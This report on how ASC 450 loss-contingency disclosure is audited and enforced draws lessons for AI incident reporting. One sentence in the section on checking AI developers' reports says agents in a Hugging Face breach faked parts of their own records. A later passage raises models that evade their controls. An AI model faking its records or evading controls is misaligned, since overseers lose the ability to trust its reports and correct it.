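Carnall's answer removed an excuse but gave auditors no new information. The company must estimate its loss and the auditor must check the estimate, although the lawyers can still decline to give the auditor their view. The lawyers may also write the disclosure that the auditor has to review. Carnall recalled that after a speech in November 2010, accounting chiefs from some very large companies told him that they agreed, but that their lawyers would not let them touch the note on contingencies.

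### The standard in force

AS 2505 is still the standard, but it is dated. It refers to ASC 450 by its old name, SFAS 5, and reprints the ABA's 1975 policy as an exhibit. PCAOB adopted the profession's existing standards on an interim basis in 2003, and those it has not since replaced are substantially unchanged. The agenda in PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, updated in November 2026, lists no project to revise AS 2505.

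In May 2024 the PCAOB adopted a new standard on auditors' general responsibilities, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor*. Two years later, the board's new leaders dropped nearly all the rule-writing projects they had inherited, as Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported.

One of the projects already set aside may matter more for lawsuits than any change to the inquiry letter. In 2023 PCAOB proposed tougher duties for auditors when clients may have broken the law. Illegal conduct often leads to claims that nobody has made yet. Investor advocates supported the proposal and audit firms criticised it. *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* (Ho, 2026) reports that PCAOB is now considering it again. An auditor who looked harder for illegal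 conduct would depend less on the managers' own list, which is the weakest part of the inquiry process.

### Does it matter who the auditor is?

Auditors who know this kind of case seem to get earlier disclosure from their clients. *Auditor Experience and the Timeliness of Litigation Loss Contingency Disclosures* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2018) compared companies whose auditor specialised in their industry in the same city with companies whose auditor did not. The specialists' clients disclosed possible losses sooner, but only when the press had not already covered the case. The paper traced the difference to auditors whose office had already audited companies in that industry that were defending lawsuits. Knowing the industry helps an auditor notice when a client has applied the rule badly, and experience of litigation helps them recognise a serious case.

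The limit to cases without press coverage makes sense, because an auditor can bring a disclosure forward only when the company could still stay silent. Those cases also matter most to investors.

Still, companies choose their auditors. Those that intend to be open may prefer specialists, while those with something to hide may avoid them. The study traced the effect to experience with litigation, which makes it less likely that these choices explain the whole effect but does not rule it out. The study also measured when companies disclosed, not whether they gave a figure.

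Huang and colleagues studied the amounts companies record. Besides the effect of expert auditors described above, they found that companies avoided accruals to meet profit forecasts more often when those companies mattered more to the auditor's business. Suppose an audit office earns $20 million a year, of which one client pays $4 million and another $100,000. Both clients argue that a $2 million loss is only "reasonably possible". If the office insists on an accrual and the client leaves, the office loses a fifth of its income in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

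The two results can apply to the same auditor, who may be both expert and dependent on the client. An office with long experience of litigation in one industry may well have gained it because its main clients are a few big companies in that industry.

Older evidence suggests that audit firms differ in the opinions they give. Schultz's *Audit Reports For Litigation Loss Contingencies* examined the kind of audit opinion received by 212 US companies defending lawsuits. A company's size and the identity of its audit firm helped explain its opinion, while its debt, profitability and ready cash added nothing. Some of the difference between firms may be due to the kind of clients each attracts, but investors would hope for opinions that depend much more on the lawsuit and the company's ability to pay than on which firm signs them.

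If audit firms differ, companies have a reason to shop around for an auditor. Research summarised by the American Accounting Association found that companies do this and that it makes their reporting less transparent, especially when they change auditors. The researchers suggested that regulators might intervene in the choice of the next auditor.

### Critical audit matters

Since 2019, auditors have also had to describe any critical audit matter (CAM) in their report, which lets them point investors to a difficult judgement without disagreeing with the company about it. The *2024 Critical Audit Matters Report* (2024) defines a CAM as a matter that the auditor discussed, or should have discussed, with the directors who oversee the audit, that relates to material accounts or disclosures, and that involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment". A large lawsuit whose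 outcome the lawyers won't predict seems an obvious candidate.

Auditors do use critical audit matters (CAMs) for litigation. Contingencies were among the topics in the first batch of reports, though they appeared less often than goodwill, revenue and income taxes, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2019).

It is uncertain whether this changed what companies tell investors about lawsuits, because there seems to be no study of litigation CAMs alone. The best evidence, from Burke and colleagues (2023), covers CAMs on every subject. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change at companies subject to the new rule with the change over the same period at companies that were not. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* reports that managers made significant changes to the notes in their accounts in anticipation of what the auditor would write. Managers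 presumably do not want the auditor's paragraph on a lawsuit to be more informative than the company's own.

On average, share prices did not react to CAMs as they would to new information, which suggests that investors learned little from them. According to the abstract in MassCPAs' *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters*, Burke and colleagues also built models to predict how many CAMs a company's auditor would report and on which subjects. The market reacted negatively when an auditor flagged something the models had not predicted, though the researchers describe this evidence as limited and early.

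So the requirement probably made companies revise their notes, but the revisions probably gave investors little new information. After a CAM about a lawsuit, a company could add a paragraph on how hard the case is to predict and still leave out the figure.

CAMs may also protect the auditor. *New 'Critical Audit Matters' Serve as Warning for Investors* (UT News, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants took a flagged area as a warning rather than a sign that the auditor had been careless. One of the researchers compared a CAM to a warning label that shifts a little of the risk of loss from the auditor to the reader. An auditor who suspects that an accrual is too low could therefore flag the lawsuit as a difficult judgement instead of disputing the number with the client. The experiment suggests a motive for doing this, but it did not test whether auditors do.

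Ho reports that the average number of CAMs per company has also kept falling and that the PCAOB wanted to know why. Some stakeholders worry that very hard-to-audit areas may not meet the definition of a CAM. PCAOB staff plan another review before deciding whether to change anything.

### Who could check an AI developer's reports?

California's SB 53 doesn't require an outsider to check a developer's incident reports before they go to the state. Several kinds of organisation could take on something like the auditor's role. Their job would be easier in one respect, because they would mostly be judging what a model has already done, whereas a financial auditor has to judge a prediction about what a court will do. They could often settle the matter from the developer's records, without needing anyone's opinion. That depends on the records being accurate, and the agents in the Hugging Face breach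 had faked parts of their own records.

| Checker | Access | Who pays | Professional standards | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditor | Company records and lawyers' replies; a refusal can cost the company its clean opinion | The company | Binding PCAOB standards and PCAOB inspections | Regulators can punish the auditor and investors can sue |
| Outside evaluator invited by a developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | Varies; sometimes donors | The evaluator's own methods | Mostly contract and reputation |
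| Auditor required by state law (Illinois from 2028) | Depends on the law's terms and how the state enforces them | Probably the developer | No equivalent of PCAOB yet | Untested |
| EU AI Office and experts it appoints | Can demand documents and access to a model | The EU | Rules on independence; few on method | EU courts can review its fines |
| Government institute | Mostly by agreement with the developer | Taxpayers | Its own methods | Answers to its government |

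Outside evaluators have the most practical experience of working inside developers, but their weak point is limited access. METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI within the agreed limits described earlier. They were not certifying OpenAI's reports, so they did not need to see everything. A financial auditor who accepted such limits, however, could not have given a clean opinion, and the client would have had to explain that to its investors. An AI developer can still release its next model if it offers evaluators narrow terms or none.

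Payment is less of a problem in AI evaluation than it looks, and access may be more of one. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of models and computing credits. This removes the fee that seems to make auditors lenient. But an evaluator of frontier models needs access to models that only a handful of companies have, and any of them can decline to invite it back, so every developer is an important client in the sense used in Huang and colleagues' study.

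Evaluators' lack of liability has advantages and disadvantages. Investors can sue an auditor over a bad opinion, though such suits became fewer and cheaper between 1996 and 2016. The threat of a suit gives the auditor a reason to be careful, but also a reason to avoid saying anything that might turn out to be wrong. An evaluator that faces little legal risk can publish a suspicion, but it may suffer no more than embarrassment if it misses something serious.

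A legal duty to be audited would solve part of the access problem, because the developer would have to let an auditor in. How well Illinois's audits work will depend largely on who selects the auditor. If developers choose and pay, as companies do for financial audits, they will be able to look for a lenient auditor, and the market will be so small that losing a single client will matter to any auditor. A state could limit this by appointing the auditor itself, or by making developers explain to the state why they dismissed one. It would also have to decide whether the auditor should check that a developer follows its own safety policy, that it has reported every incident, or both, since these are different jobs.

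EU law relies more on officials. The AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can do this when a provider has supplied insufficient information, so the October 2026 information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic could be a first step toward an evaluation. The Code of Practice adds a commitment to use independent external evaluators, with exceptions, including one for providers that searched and found nobody qualified. Providers assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses the act lists.

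Of these, the AI Office has the powers most like an auditor's, since a provider that refuses to cooperate risks a fine. However, it steps in case by case, whereas an auditor returns every year whether or not anyone suspects a problem, and so has a chance to find a case that nobody outside the company has heard of.

Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, avoid the problem of fees and can hire people with rare technical skills. But they have generally worked with the developers' consent, and they would need a right to see the logs to check incident reports. Even with that right, an institute might face a conflict of interest, because a government that wants its AI companies to succeed may not welcome an embarrassing finding about one of them.

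Whoever does the checking will soon face the problem that produced the treaty. A developer that suspects a serious incident will probably ask a law firm to investigate, partly so that the findings are privileged. If an evaluator asks to see them, the firm will warn that handing them over could make them available to anyone who sues. Unless lawmakers intervene, lawyers and evaluators will have to negotiate their own rules, and lawyers' duty to their clients will push those rules towards disclosing little, as it did in 1975. The solution Young proposed for auditors would work here too. A law could let a developer show privileged findings to a recognised evaluator and keep its privilege against everyone else.

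Other parts of the audit could be applied to AI risk reporting without a new law. An evaluator could ask the developer for a list of every event it considered reporting, including those it judged to be just below the threshold, and then check the list for omissions against records kept for other purposes, such as monitoring alerts, staff messages and invoices from security contractors. The evaluator could also ask the engineers who handled each event whether they agree with the classification, as auditors ask lawyers about managers' estimates. Engineers have no attorney-client privilege to protect, so they could answer the question that lawyers avoid, though some would first need protection from their employer.

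## What enforcement has achieved

If a company hides a likely loss and its auditor doesn't catch it, the SEC can fine the company and its officers, and investors can sue. Five cases that the SEC brought between 2016 and 2022 show the results of its enforcement. Every defendant settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing, so the facts of each case come from the SEC's account.

### RPM International and General Motors

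In 2011 the Department of Justice (DOJ) began investigating whether RPM International, an Ohio chemical company, had overcharged on government contracts. Edward Moore, RPM's general counsel, ran the company's response. RPM sent DOJ several analyses that put the overcharges at $11.9 million or more, promised a settlement offer by a certain date, and then raised its estimate to about $28 million, according to *SEC Settles Case with Company and Its General Counsel Over Disclosure Failures* (Coopersmith, 2016). The SEC (2016) alleged that Moore kept these facts from the chief executive, the finance chief, the board's audit committee and the outside auditors.

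RPM should have disclosed the investigation in its report for the first quarter of its 2013 financial year, but did not do so until its third-quarter report. In August 2013, RPM settled with DOJ for almost $61 million, and a year later it restated three quarters of accounts. The SEC sued RPM and Moore in September 2016. After four years of litigation, RPM agreed to a $2 million penalty and Moore paid $22,500. The final judgment, which the SEC (2020) announced that December, covered reporting, record-keeping and internal controls but not the antifraud provisions in the original complaint. The announcement still described Moore as RPM's general counsel. Chen and colleagues saw the general counsel as a gatekeeper who makes early warnings more likely, but RPM's general counsel withheld the information.

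In April 2012 a General Motors (GM) engineer told his supervisor that a faulty ignition switch was probably the reason airbags had failed in some crashes, and the supervisor told a senior manager and a GM lawyer the same day. The accountants who estimated the cost of recalls did not hear of it until November 2013, 19 months later, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of General Motors Company* (2017). GM normally told them about a problem only after putting it on an "Emerging Issues List", and by then it already considered a recall probable. The accountants therefore had no chance to consider whether a loss was reasonably possible, the level of likelihood at which ASC 450 requires disclosure but not an accrual.

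GM accrued $41 million for recall costs in December 2013 and recalled 619,122 vehicles the following February. The recall grew to 2.6 million vehicles, and GM set up a $625 million fund for victims, according to Accounting Today's *GM to pay $1 million to settle accounting charges*. The lawyer who handled the fund linked the defect to 124 deaths and 275 injuries. In January 2017 the SEC fined GM $1 million for having no reliable way of getting news from its engineers to its accountants. It did not find that GM's accounts were wrong, and the $41 million was less than 0.7 percent of GM's 2013 profit after tax.

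### Mylan

The EpiPen, an injector for severe allergic reactions, brought Mylan about $1 billion a year. Mylan classified it as a generic drug, which let the company pay lower rebates to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The SEC (2019) set out the dates in its complaint.

| Date | What Mylan knew | What investors learned |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | The Medicaid agency tells Mylan that its classification is wrong | In the 2014 annual report, only that an authority "may" disagree with Mylan |
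| November 2014 | DOJ sends a subpoena | Nothing |
| October 2015 | Mylan gives DOJ an estimate of $12–42 million in damages for a single quarter | Nothing in the next quarterly report, where the SEC thought disclosure was due |
| June 2016 | Mylan estimates damages for 2015 alone at $114–260 million, which a court could triple | Nothing, though Mylan is selling notes and offering shares |
| July 2016 | DOJ is ready to sue, and Mylan offers $50 million | Nothing |
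| 9 August 2016 | DOJ has rejected the offer and asked for much more | Quarterly results with no accrual and no mention of the investigation |
| 2 September 2016 | – | Members of Congress accuse Mylan of underpaying, and its shares fall 4.7 percent |
| 7 October 2016 | Mylan agrees to pay $465 million | The investigation and the settlement, both for the first time |

Mylan's August results are the clearest breach. The company had already offered $50 million to settle, so it should have recorded a loss of at least that much, but it recorded none. It had disclosed DOJ investigations of its other drugs, so it knew how to disclose such investigations.

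Mylan's 2015 annual report also repeated the warning that an authority "may" disagree, more than a year after the Medicaid agency had disagreed. The SEC treated this as a separate violation from the missing disclosure and the missing accrual. In September 2019, Mylan agreed to pay $30 million (SEC, *Mylan to Pay $30 Million for Disclosure and Accounting Failure*, 2019).

### Healthcare Services Group and Spyr

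In early 2014 Healthcare Services Group, which provides cleaning and catering to healthcare facilities, agreed to settle three wage lawsuits in California for between $2.5 million and $3 million. Its finance chief, John Shea, had taken part in the mediation. The company recorded no loss and reported earnings of 21 cents a share, exactly what analysts expected. Recording the settlement would have left it a cent short. It recorded $2.5 million two quarters later, when other charges had already produced a net loss of $22.2 million and the settlement no longer affected whether it met forecasts.

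In June 2015 the company agreed to pay up to $8 million to settle another wage suit, and again it recorded nothing for the settlement. It reported earnings of 23 cents a share for that quarter and 24 cents for the next, meeting the forecast and announcing a company record both times. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Healthcare Services Group, Inc* (2021), the correct figures were 17 and 18 cents. When the company recorded the loss at the end of the year, it earned 13 cents a share, half of what analysts expected.

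Shea reasoned that a loss was not probable until the court had approved the settlement. The SEC disagreed because the company had already decided to pay. The company paid a $6 million penalty, Shea paid $50,000 and the controller paid $10,000. Shea also lost the right to practise before the SEC as an accountant for at least two years. Shea stayed on as chief administrative officer, according to Radical Compliance's *Firm Fined on Loss Contingency Failures*.

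The auditor failed here even though the company's law firms wrote to it every quarter about both sets of cases, including the settlement talks. In four quarterly reviews, the auditor recorded in its working papers, after discussions with managers, that nothing significant had changed.

The SEC found the case through its EPS Initiative, which analyzes data to look for suspicious earnings per share, according to the SEC (2021). The companies in the first three cases had met or just beaten forecasts for several quarters before reporting a sharp drop. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Continues to Scrutinize Earnings Management Through Its EPS Initiative* reports that those companies paid over $12 million in total.

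The fifth case was against officers accused of lying to auditors. The SEC was investigating Spyr, a small listed company, and in April 2017 SEC staff sent it a Wells notice, a formal warning that they planned to recommend charges. Settlement talks failed the following January. Within days, managers and a director told the auditors that they knew of no possible violations of the law, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Brings Charges Against Director and Former Executive Officers*. In March the chief executive, finance chief and board chair exchanged texts about the coming complaint, including the line "we really need to get this 10-K filed ASAP". Spyr filed the 10-K, its annual report, on 2 April 2018 without mentioning the investigation, although it had told SEC staff that any financial penalty would "effectively kill" the company.

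Spyr later agreed to a $500,000 penalty and joint liability for another $2 million, according to the SEC's *Joseph Fiore, Berkshire Capital Management Company, Inc., and Eat at Joe's, Ltd*. In September 2022, the SEC charged the three individuals, who agreed to pay a total of $135,000 (SEC, 2022). The former chief executive and finance chief also accepted three-year bans from running public companies.

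### What silence cost

In the table below, a disclosure was due by the filing deadline for the first report that should have included it. The SEC did not fix a date for GM, so the count for GM starts when its staff first understood the defect, the earliest defensible date.

| Case | Disclosure due | Loss disclosed or recorded | Loss | Penalty | Penalty as share of loss | Months from due date to penalty |
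|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPM | October 2012 | April 2013 | $61 million | $2 million | 3% | 98 |
| GM | April 2012 at the earliest | December 2013 | $41 million | $1 million | 2% | 57 |
| Mylan | November 2015 | October 2016 | $465 million | $30 million | 6% | 47 |
| Healthcare Services Group | May 2014 | Late 2014 and end of 2015 | About $11 million | $6 million | 55% | 87 |
| Spyr's officers | April 2018 | After May 2018 | $0.5–2.5 million | $135,000 | 5–27% | 54 |

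The four companies paid $39 million in penalties on losses of about $578 million, or 7 percent. The company with the smallest loss paid by far the largest share of its loss. GM's penalty was less than 0.2 percent of the victims' fund.

A company that discloses a loss late still has to pay it, so a penalty deters late disclosure if it exceeds what the company gained by waiting. Mylan may have gained a lot, because it sold notes in December 2015 and June 2016 while its investors knew nothing of the investigation. Lou linked fuller disclosure to interest rates a tenth of a percentage point higher. On $3 billion of ten-year bonds, that would add $30 million in interest, which equals Mylan's entire penalty. The comparison is rough because Lou's figure concerns the share of all lawsuits a company discloses, not one large investigation.

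Companies usually justify silence by saying that disclosure would help the other side. That excuse was weak in the four cases involving lawsuits and investigations, because the other side already knew what investors didn't. RPM and Mylan had given DOJ their own estimates of the damages, Healthcare Services Group had agreed to settlements with the plaintiffs, and Spyr's opponent was the SEC.

This is probably also why the SEC could bring these cases. It had dated offers, letters and text messages that showed what managers knew. A manager who expects to lose a trial but never writes that down leaves much less evidence. All five are therefore easier cases, and they are little evidence of how often the SEC catches the harder ones. Radical Compliance notes that accounting cases about loss contingencies are uncommon.

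Individuals paid $217,500 in total across the five cases, and the SEC charged nobody personally in the GM and Mylan cases. Shareholders, including those the companies had failed to inform, bore the other $39 million.

### Did other companies disclose more?

GM reorganised its recall process in 2014 so that its accountants would hear about defects earlier. But it did so during a public scandal over the recall and three years before the SEC's order, so the $1 million fine can hardly have caused the change.

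Evidence on companies in general comes from comment letters, a milder tool that SEC staff use to ask a company to explain or improve a filing. In the 2021 draft, Billings and colleagues found that, other things being equal, a company that had received a letter about its litigation disclosures was more likely to disclose a suit that arrived within the next year. When the researchers split the suits by outcome, the link was significant only for suits that companies settled, though far fewer suits ended in a loss.

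Most of the letters concerned the quality of existing disclosures. SEC staff seldom asked about suits that a company had left out, and often could not have known about them. The letters therefore went mostly to companies that already disclosed lawsuits, some of which might have disclosed the next one without a letter.

SEC staff sent more of these letters between 2008 and 2012 and fewer afterwards. Disclosure rates fell after 2011, especially for suits that companies lost. Up to 2011, companies were more likely to disclose suits they went on to lose than suits they went on to win, but from 2012 to 2016 the difference was no longer significant. The letters may have improved disclosure only while the SEC kept sending them. Billings and colleagues also consider whether letters became rarer because companies were complying better, but that explanation fits poorly with the fall in disclosure of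 lost suits.

Nor is there evidence that the fines made companies in general more forthcoming about lawsuits. In the team's 2024 summary, which uses a longer sample than the 2021 draft, the share of lost suits that companies disclosed was 4.4 percent in 2020, well below its 2010 peak. By then the SEC had charged RPM, GM and Mylan. This isn't a fair test of the fines, though, because two of those cases were about government investigations, which do not appear on a court docket, and GM's was about a recall.

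### Shareholder suits

Investors can sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5 if a company intentionally misled them about something material and they lost money as a result. These suits usually follow a sharp fall in the share price. *Post-litigation reporting conservatism* (Heflin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that they cost more than SEC penalties, with an average settlement of about $50 million since 1995.

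Heflin and colleagues studied whether such suits make a company's accounts more cautious, which they measured by how much faster earnings reflect bad news than good news. They compared companies before and after a suit with similar companies that had not been sued. The sued companies became more cautious in the year of the suit and stayed that way for up to three years. Companies that had not been sued also became more cautious if they used the same audit office as one that had, presumably because an auditor who has seen one client sued is harder for the next client to persuade.

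This is better evidence of deterrence than anything in the SEC cases, but it concerns earnings as a whole. Accruing a likely lawsuit loss is one way of recording bad news early, so one would expect these accruals to follow the same pattern. However, Heflin and colleagues did not test them separately, and a company can write down bad loans sooner while still saying nothing about a lawsuit. The researchers also acknowledge that their measure of caution has known biases.

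Studies of what managers choose to tell investors are less consistent. Heflin and colleagues cite Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), who found that managers disclosed less after a shareholder suit, and Billings with other co-authors (2021), who found that managers' voluntary disclosures became more cautious. Manchiraju and colleagues (2021) studied changes in the law that made suits less of a threat and found that companies, on average, became more cautious, the opposite of what deterrence would predict. A lawsuit may lead managers to record losses sooner but say less about them. Earlier recording would help investors judge a pending case, but reduced disclosure would make that harder.

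Court rulings have been mixed too. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York let investors pursue a claim that a company had misled them by not disclosing an SEC investigation. WilmerHale observed that the ruling put pressure on companies to disclose investigations earlier. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Litigation 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, has more recently limited the use of securities law against other kinds of corporate misconduct.

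Private enforcement of accounting rules weakened in 2025. Investors filed 34 class actions with accounting allegations, down from 57 in 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *Accounting Class Action Filings and Settlements 2025 Review and Analysis*. This was the first decline in four years, so it may be temporary.

A change in SEC policy could matter more. In 2025 the SEC voted three to one to accept clauses that send shareholders' claims to private arbitration, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q3 2025* (2026). The majority reasoned that securities law does not guarantee investors a class action. The dissenting commissioner, Caroline Crenshaw, called the change harmful to investors. The policy covers both listed companies and companies going public.

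A shareholder with a $2,000 loss will rarely go to arbitration alone, so a company that requires arbitration has less reason to fear a suit for failing to disclose. Arbitration is also private. If it replaced class actions, there would be no public court records for the type of suit that companies disclose most reliably.

### Fines under the AI laws

Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, up to $1 million per violation. Penalties apply only to large frontier developers (revenue above $500 million), so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident faces no fine. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Illinois the attorney general receives incident reports directly, so a prosecutor there will see them without having to ask.

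The EU can impose much larger fines. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
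| New York, later violations | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| EU, general-purpose models | 3% of revenue or €15 million | 3% or slightly more | 3% |

A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Its maximum fine in the EU would be $600 million.

The state fines also look small next to the harm. Under SB 53, an incident that causes only property damage must exceed $1 billion in damage to count, so the maximum fine for hiding one is at most 0.1 percent of the loss, while even GM paid 2 percent. A developer could commit several violations over one incident, for example by failing to report it and then making false statements about it, but it would take 30 violations at the maximum fine to match Mylan's penalty. If reporting an incident costs a developer more than $1 million in lost business or a lower share price, the California fine cannot change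 its decision even when detection is certain, so fear of exposure would have to deter it from hiding the incident.

SB 53 does allow a case similar to GM's. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and California can penalise it for not following that framework. If engineers noticed a problem and the people who file reports never heard about it, the attorney general might have a case without proving that the incident was reportable. A breach of the framework may be easier to prove than the disputed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Much would depend on how specific the framework was, and developers write their own.

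Only the authorities can enforce these reporting duties, because neither California nor New York gives victims or investors a right to sue over a missing report. Investors in a listed developer could still sue under Rule 10b-5 if it misled them, but they would have to show that the deception caused their losses. They would therefore have no claim over a hidden incident that never affected the share price.

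No developer is publicly known to have paid a fine under any of these laws. New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until January 2027, and California decided that its best-known incident didn't have to be reported. In the EU, the AI Office has gone no further than sending information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. The SEC took about four to eight years to impose its penalties. At that pace, a developer that hid an incident in January 2027 would be fined between the end of 2030 and early 2035, probably long after it had retired the model.

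### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The most intrusive American investigation of AI developers' safety incidents so far relies on a much older law, which lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, act against unfair or deceptive practices. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the inquiry had begun that summer. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

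Supporters of the inquiry could point to Mylan, which said that something "may" happen when it already had. A developer makes the same kind of statement if it tells customers that its models might one day evade their controls when it has already caught them doing so. State officials who receive a short incident report cannot easily check it against the developer's internal records, but the FTC can demand those records. That raises the chance of detecting incidents with no outside victim, which are the ones a developer risks least by not reporting.

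One argument against the inquiry is that it may discourage disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published accounts of their own incidents, and a developer that had published nothing would have given the FTC less to ask about. If other developers conclude that publishing incidents makes a subpoena more likely, they will publish fewer. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence under its general power over deceptive practices. Instead, it gets an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it. For now, then, the inquiry itself is the main penalty, and a company bears the cost of answering subpoenas whether or not it concealed anything.

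The choice of targets gives the critics only limited support. The two targets are among the largest developers, and OpenAI's best-known incident became public because Hugging Face, the victim, announced it. The SEC's comment letters also went mostly to companies that had already disclosed lawsuits, and those companies were more likely to disclose the next one. But in a comment letter the SEC asks for a better note, and the letter is easy to answer, while a subpoena can cover years of internal documents and lead to charges.

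Developers will learn more from the first charges than from the subpoenas. If the FTC charges a company because its public statements contradicted its records, the safest response for other developers is to make their statements accurate. If the evidence comes mainly from incidents the company reported honestly, lawyers will advise other developers to report less.

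## The failed attempt to require fuller disclosure, 2008 to 2012

The SEC can punish a company that breaks ASC 450, but a company that describes a lawsuit and says it cannot estimate the loss may be following the rule. Investors complained to FASB that companies used this option so often that their notes gave no basis for judging future payouts. FASB took up the complaint in 2007 and published drafts of a stricter rule in June 2008 and July 2010. It dropped the project in July 2012 after receiving hundreds of letters, most of them opposed.

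### What the drafts would have required

FASB's 2008 draft was meant to make companies disclose the figures they had been leaving out. Posner (2008), in *FASB proposes new Statement No. 5*, explained the terms to clients of the law firm Cooley. A company would have to publish the sum the plaintiff claimed, including any punitive or triple damages. If the plaintiff hadn't named a sum, the company would have to estimate the most it could lose. It would also have to predict how and when the case would end, explain the assumptions behind its figures, and describe any insurance that covered the loss.

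A company that feared disclosure would harm its defence could report similar suits as one total, or group them more broadly if that wasn't enough. In "rare" instances it could leave out its prediction of the outcome, but never the sum claimed or its estimate of the most it could lose.

The 2010 draft was milder. Gibson Dunn's *Financial Accounting Standards Board Issues Proposed Amendments to U.S. Accounting Standards* (2010) lists what FASB removed and kept.

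| | ASC 450 | 2008 draft | 2010 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote losses | Not disclosed | Disclosed if they could have a "severe impact" and should be settled or decided within a year | Disclosed if someone has made the claim and it could have a severe impact |
| Sum claimed | Not required in the notes | Required | Required if public |
| Company's own estimate | A figure or range, or a statement that it cannot estimate | Maximum loss if the plaintiff names no sum; likely range optional | Same as ASC 450 |
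| Accruals | Amount needed only if the accounts would otherwise mislead | Table of changes in the total | Amount for each suit or group of suits, and a table of changes |
| Predictions | None | Timing and most likely outcome | Timing or next steps, if known |
| Exemption for prejudice | None | Narrow | None |

In FASB's model note, described earlier, a company accrues $10 million against a $200 million patent claim and publishes neither number. Under the 2008 draft, it would have published the $200 million and its view of the likely outcome, but included the $10 million only in a total. Under the 2010 draft, it would have published both numbers, unless it grouped the suit with similar ones.

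The 2010 draft would also have required companies to report whether a loss had become more likely or larger. The company in the first section's example could print the same note even after its chance of losing had doubled, but the draft would have required it to change the note.

The 2008 draft would have required disclosure when a loss was "more than remote", instead of "reasonably possible" as in ASC 450. The two thresholds are formally the same, because ASC 450 defines "reasonably possible" in terms of "more than remote". But *Unintended Consequences of Lowering Disclosure Thresholds* (Fanning 2011) cites research in which people interpreted "reasonably possible" as a probability of roughly 50 to 60 percent and "remote" as about 10 percent. A manager who read the phrases that way could omit a suit with a 30 percent chance of loss and believe the standard allowed it.

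### Who wrote to FASB

FASB received 242 letters on the 2008 draft. Investors and other users of accounts generally supported it, while companies and lawyers generally opposed it, according to a September 2008 note from Gibson Dunn. *A content analysis of the comment letters to the FASB and IASB* (Holder, Karim and colleagues, 2013) covered 369 letters on this proposal and a related international one. It found the same division, and an overwhelmingly unfavourable response overall.

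The companies that wrote to FASB were sued unusually often. In a 2021 draft paper by Billings and colleagues, 142 of 3,230 companies, or 4.4 percent, sent a letter on one of FASB's drafts, but they were the defendants in 23 percent of the suits. The researchers expected these companies to disclose fewer of their suits than other companies did, but found no such difference over the whole period and only some evidence of one while FASB was considering the change. It is therefore not clear that the opponents were the companies with the most to hide.

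Lawyers led the opposition. Senior litigators from 13 companies, including Pfizer, General Electric and Boeing, wrote to FASB's chairman, and 135 chief legal officers signed a later protest. Even the letter from SIFMA (2008), the securities industry's trade association, came from its committee of chief lawyers.

The main investor letter came from the CFA Institute (2008), an association of investment professionals. In its 2007 survey, members rated the importance of information about litigation at 4.0 out of 5 and its quality at 3.1. Four years earlier the scores had been 4.1 and 2.8, so the gap had narrowed. The institute supported nearly everything in the draft and asked for further disclosures, including settlement offers. It warned that a company given the option to disclose a range "will choose not to do so".

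FASB agreed in September 2008 to reconsider. At a public meeting the following March, the defence lawyer Michael Young proposed that companies disclose facts and each side's contentions but no predictions. FEI's *Disclosure Is Not A Place To Try A Lawsuit, ACC Tells FASB* (2009) reports that several FASB members and staff thought they heard a consensus around this idea. Young believed his proposal would remove the problem of prejudice altogether. Alex Dimitrief of General Electric disagreed, arguing that if a company listed three defences in its accounts and left out a fourth, the plaintiff would say the company had never believed in the fourth.

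The 2010 draft partly followed Young's idea, and it drew even more letters. Accounting Today's *FASB Cancels Loss Contingencies Disclosure Project* reports 339, and the law firm Cahill's *FASB Votes to Remove the Loss Contingencies Disclosure Project from its Agenda* reports more than 350. Most letter writers opposed this draft too. Many said the problem was that companies ignored the existing rule, so FASB asked its staff to work with the SEC on compliance and wait for the results.

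On 9 July 2012 FASB voted 5–2 to drop the project rather than explore moderate changes, according to Gibson Dunn's *FASB Votes Against Continuing Loss Contingency Disclosure Reform Project* (2012). FASB's reasons, summarised the same day in Deloitte's *Disclosure of Certain Loss Contingencies* (2012), were that pressure from the SEC had already improved disclosure and that a broader project on notes to the accounts would deal with the remaining problems. FASB's chair, Leslie Seidman, said that "robust compliance" was more likely to help than another standard. Two of FASB's advisory groups had also ranked the project as a low priority.

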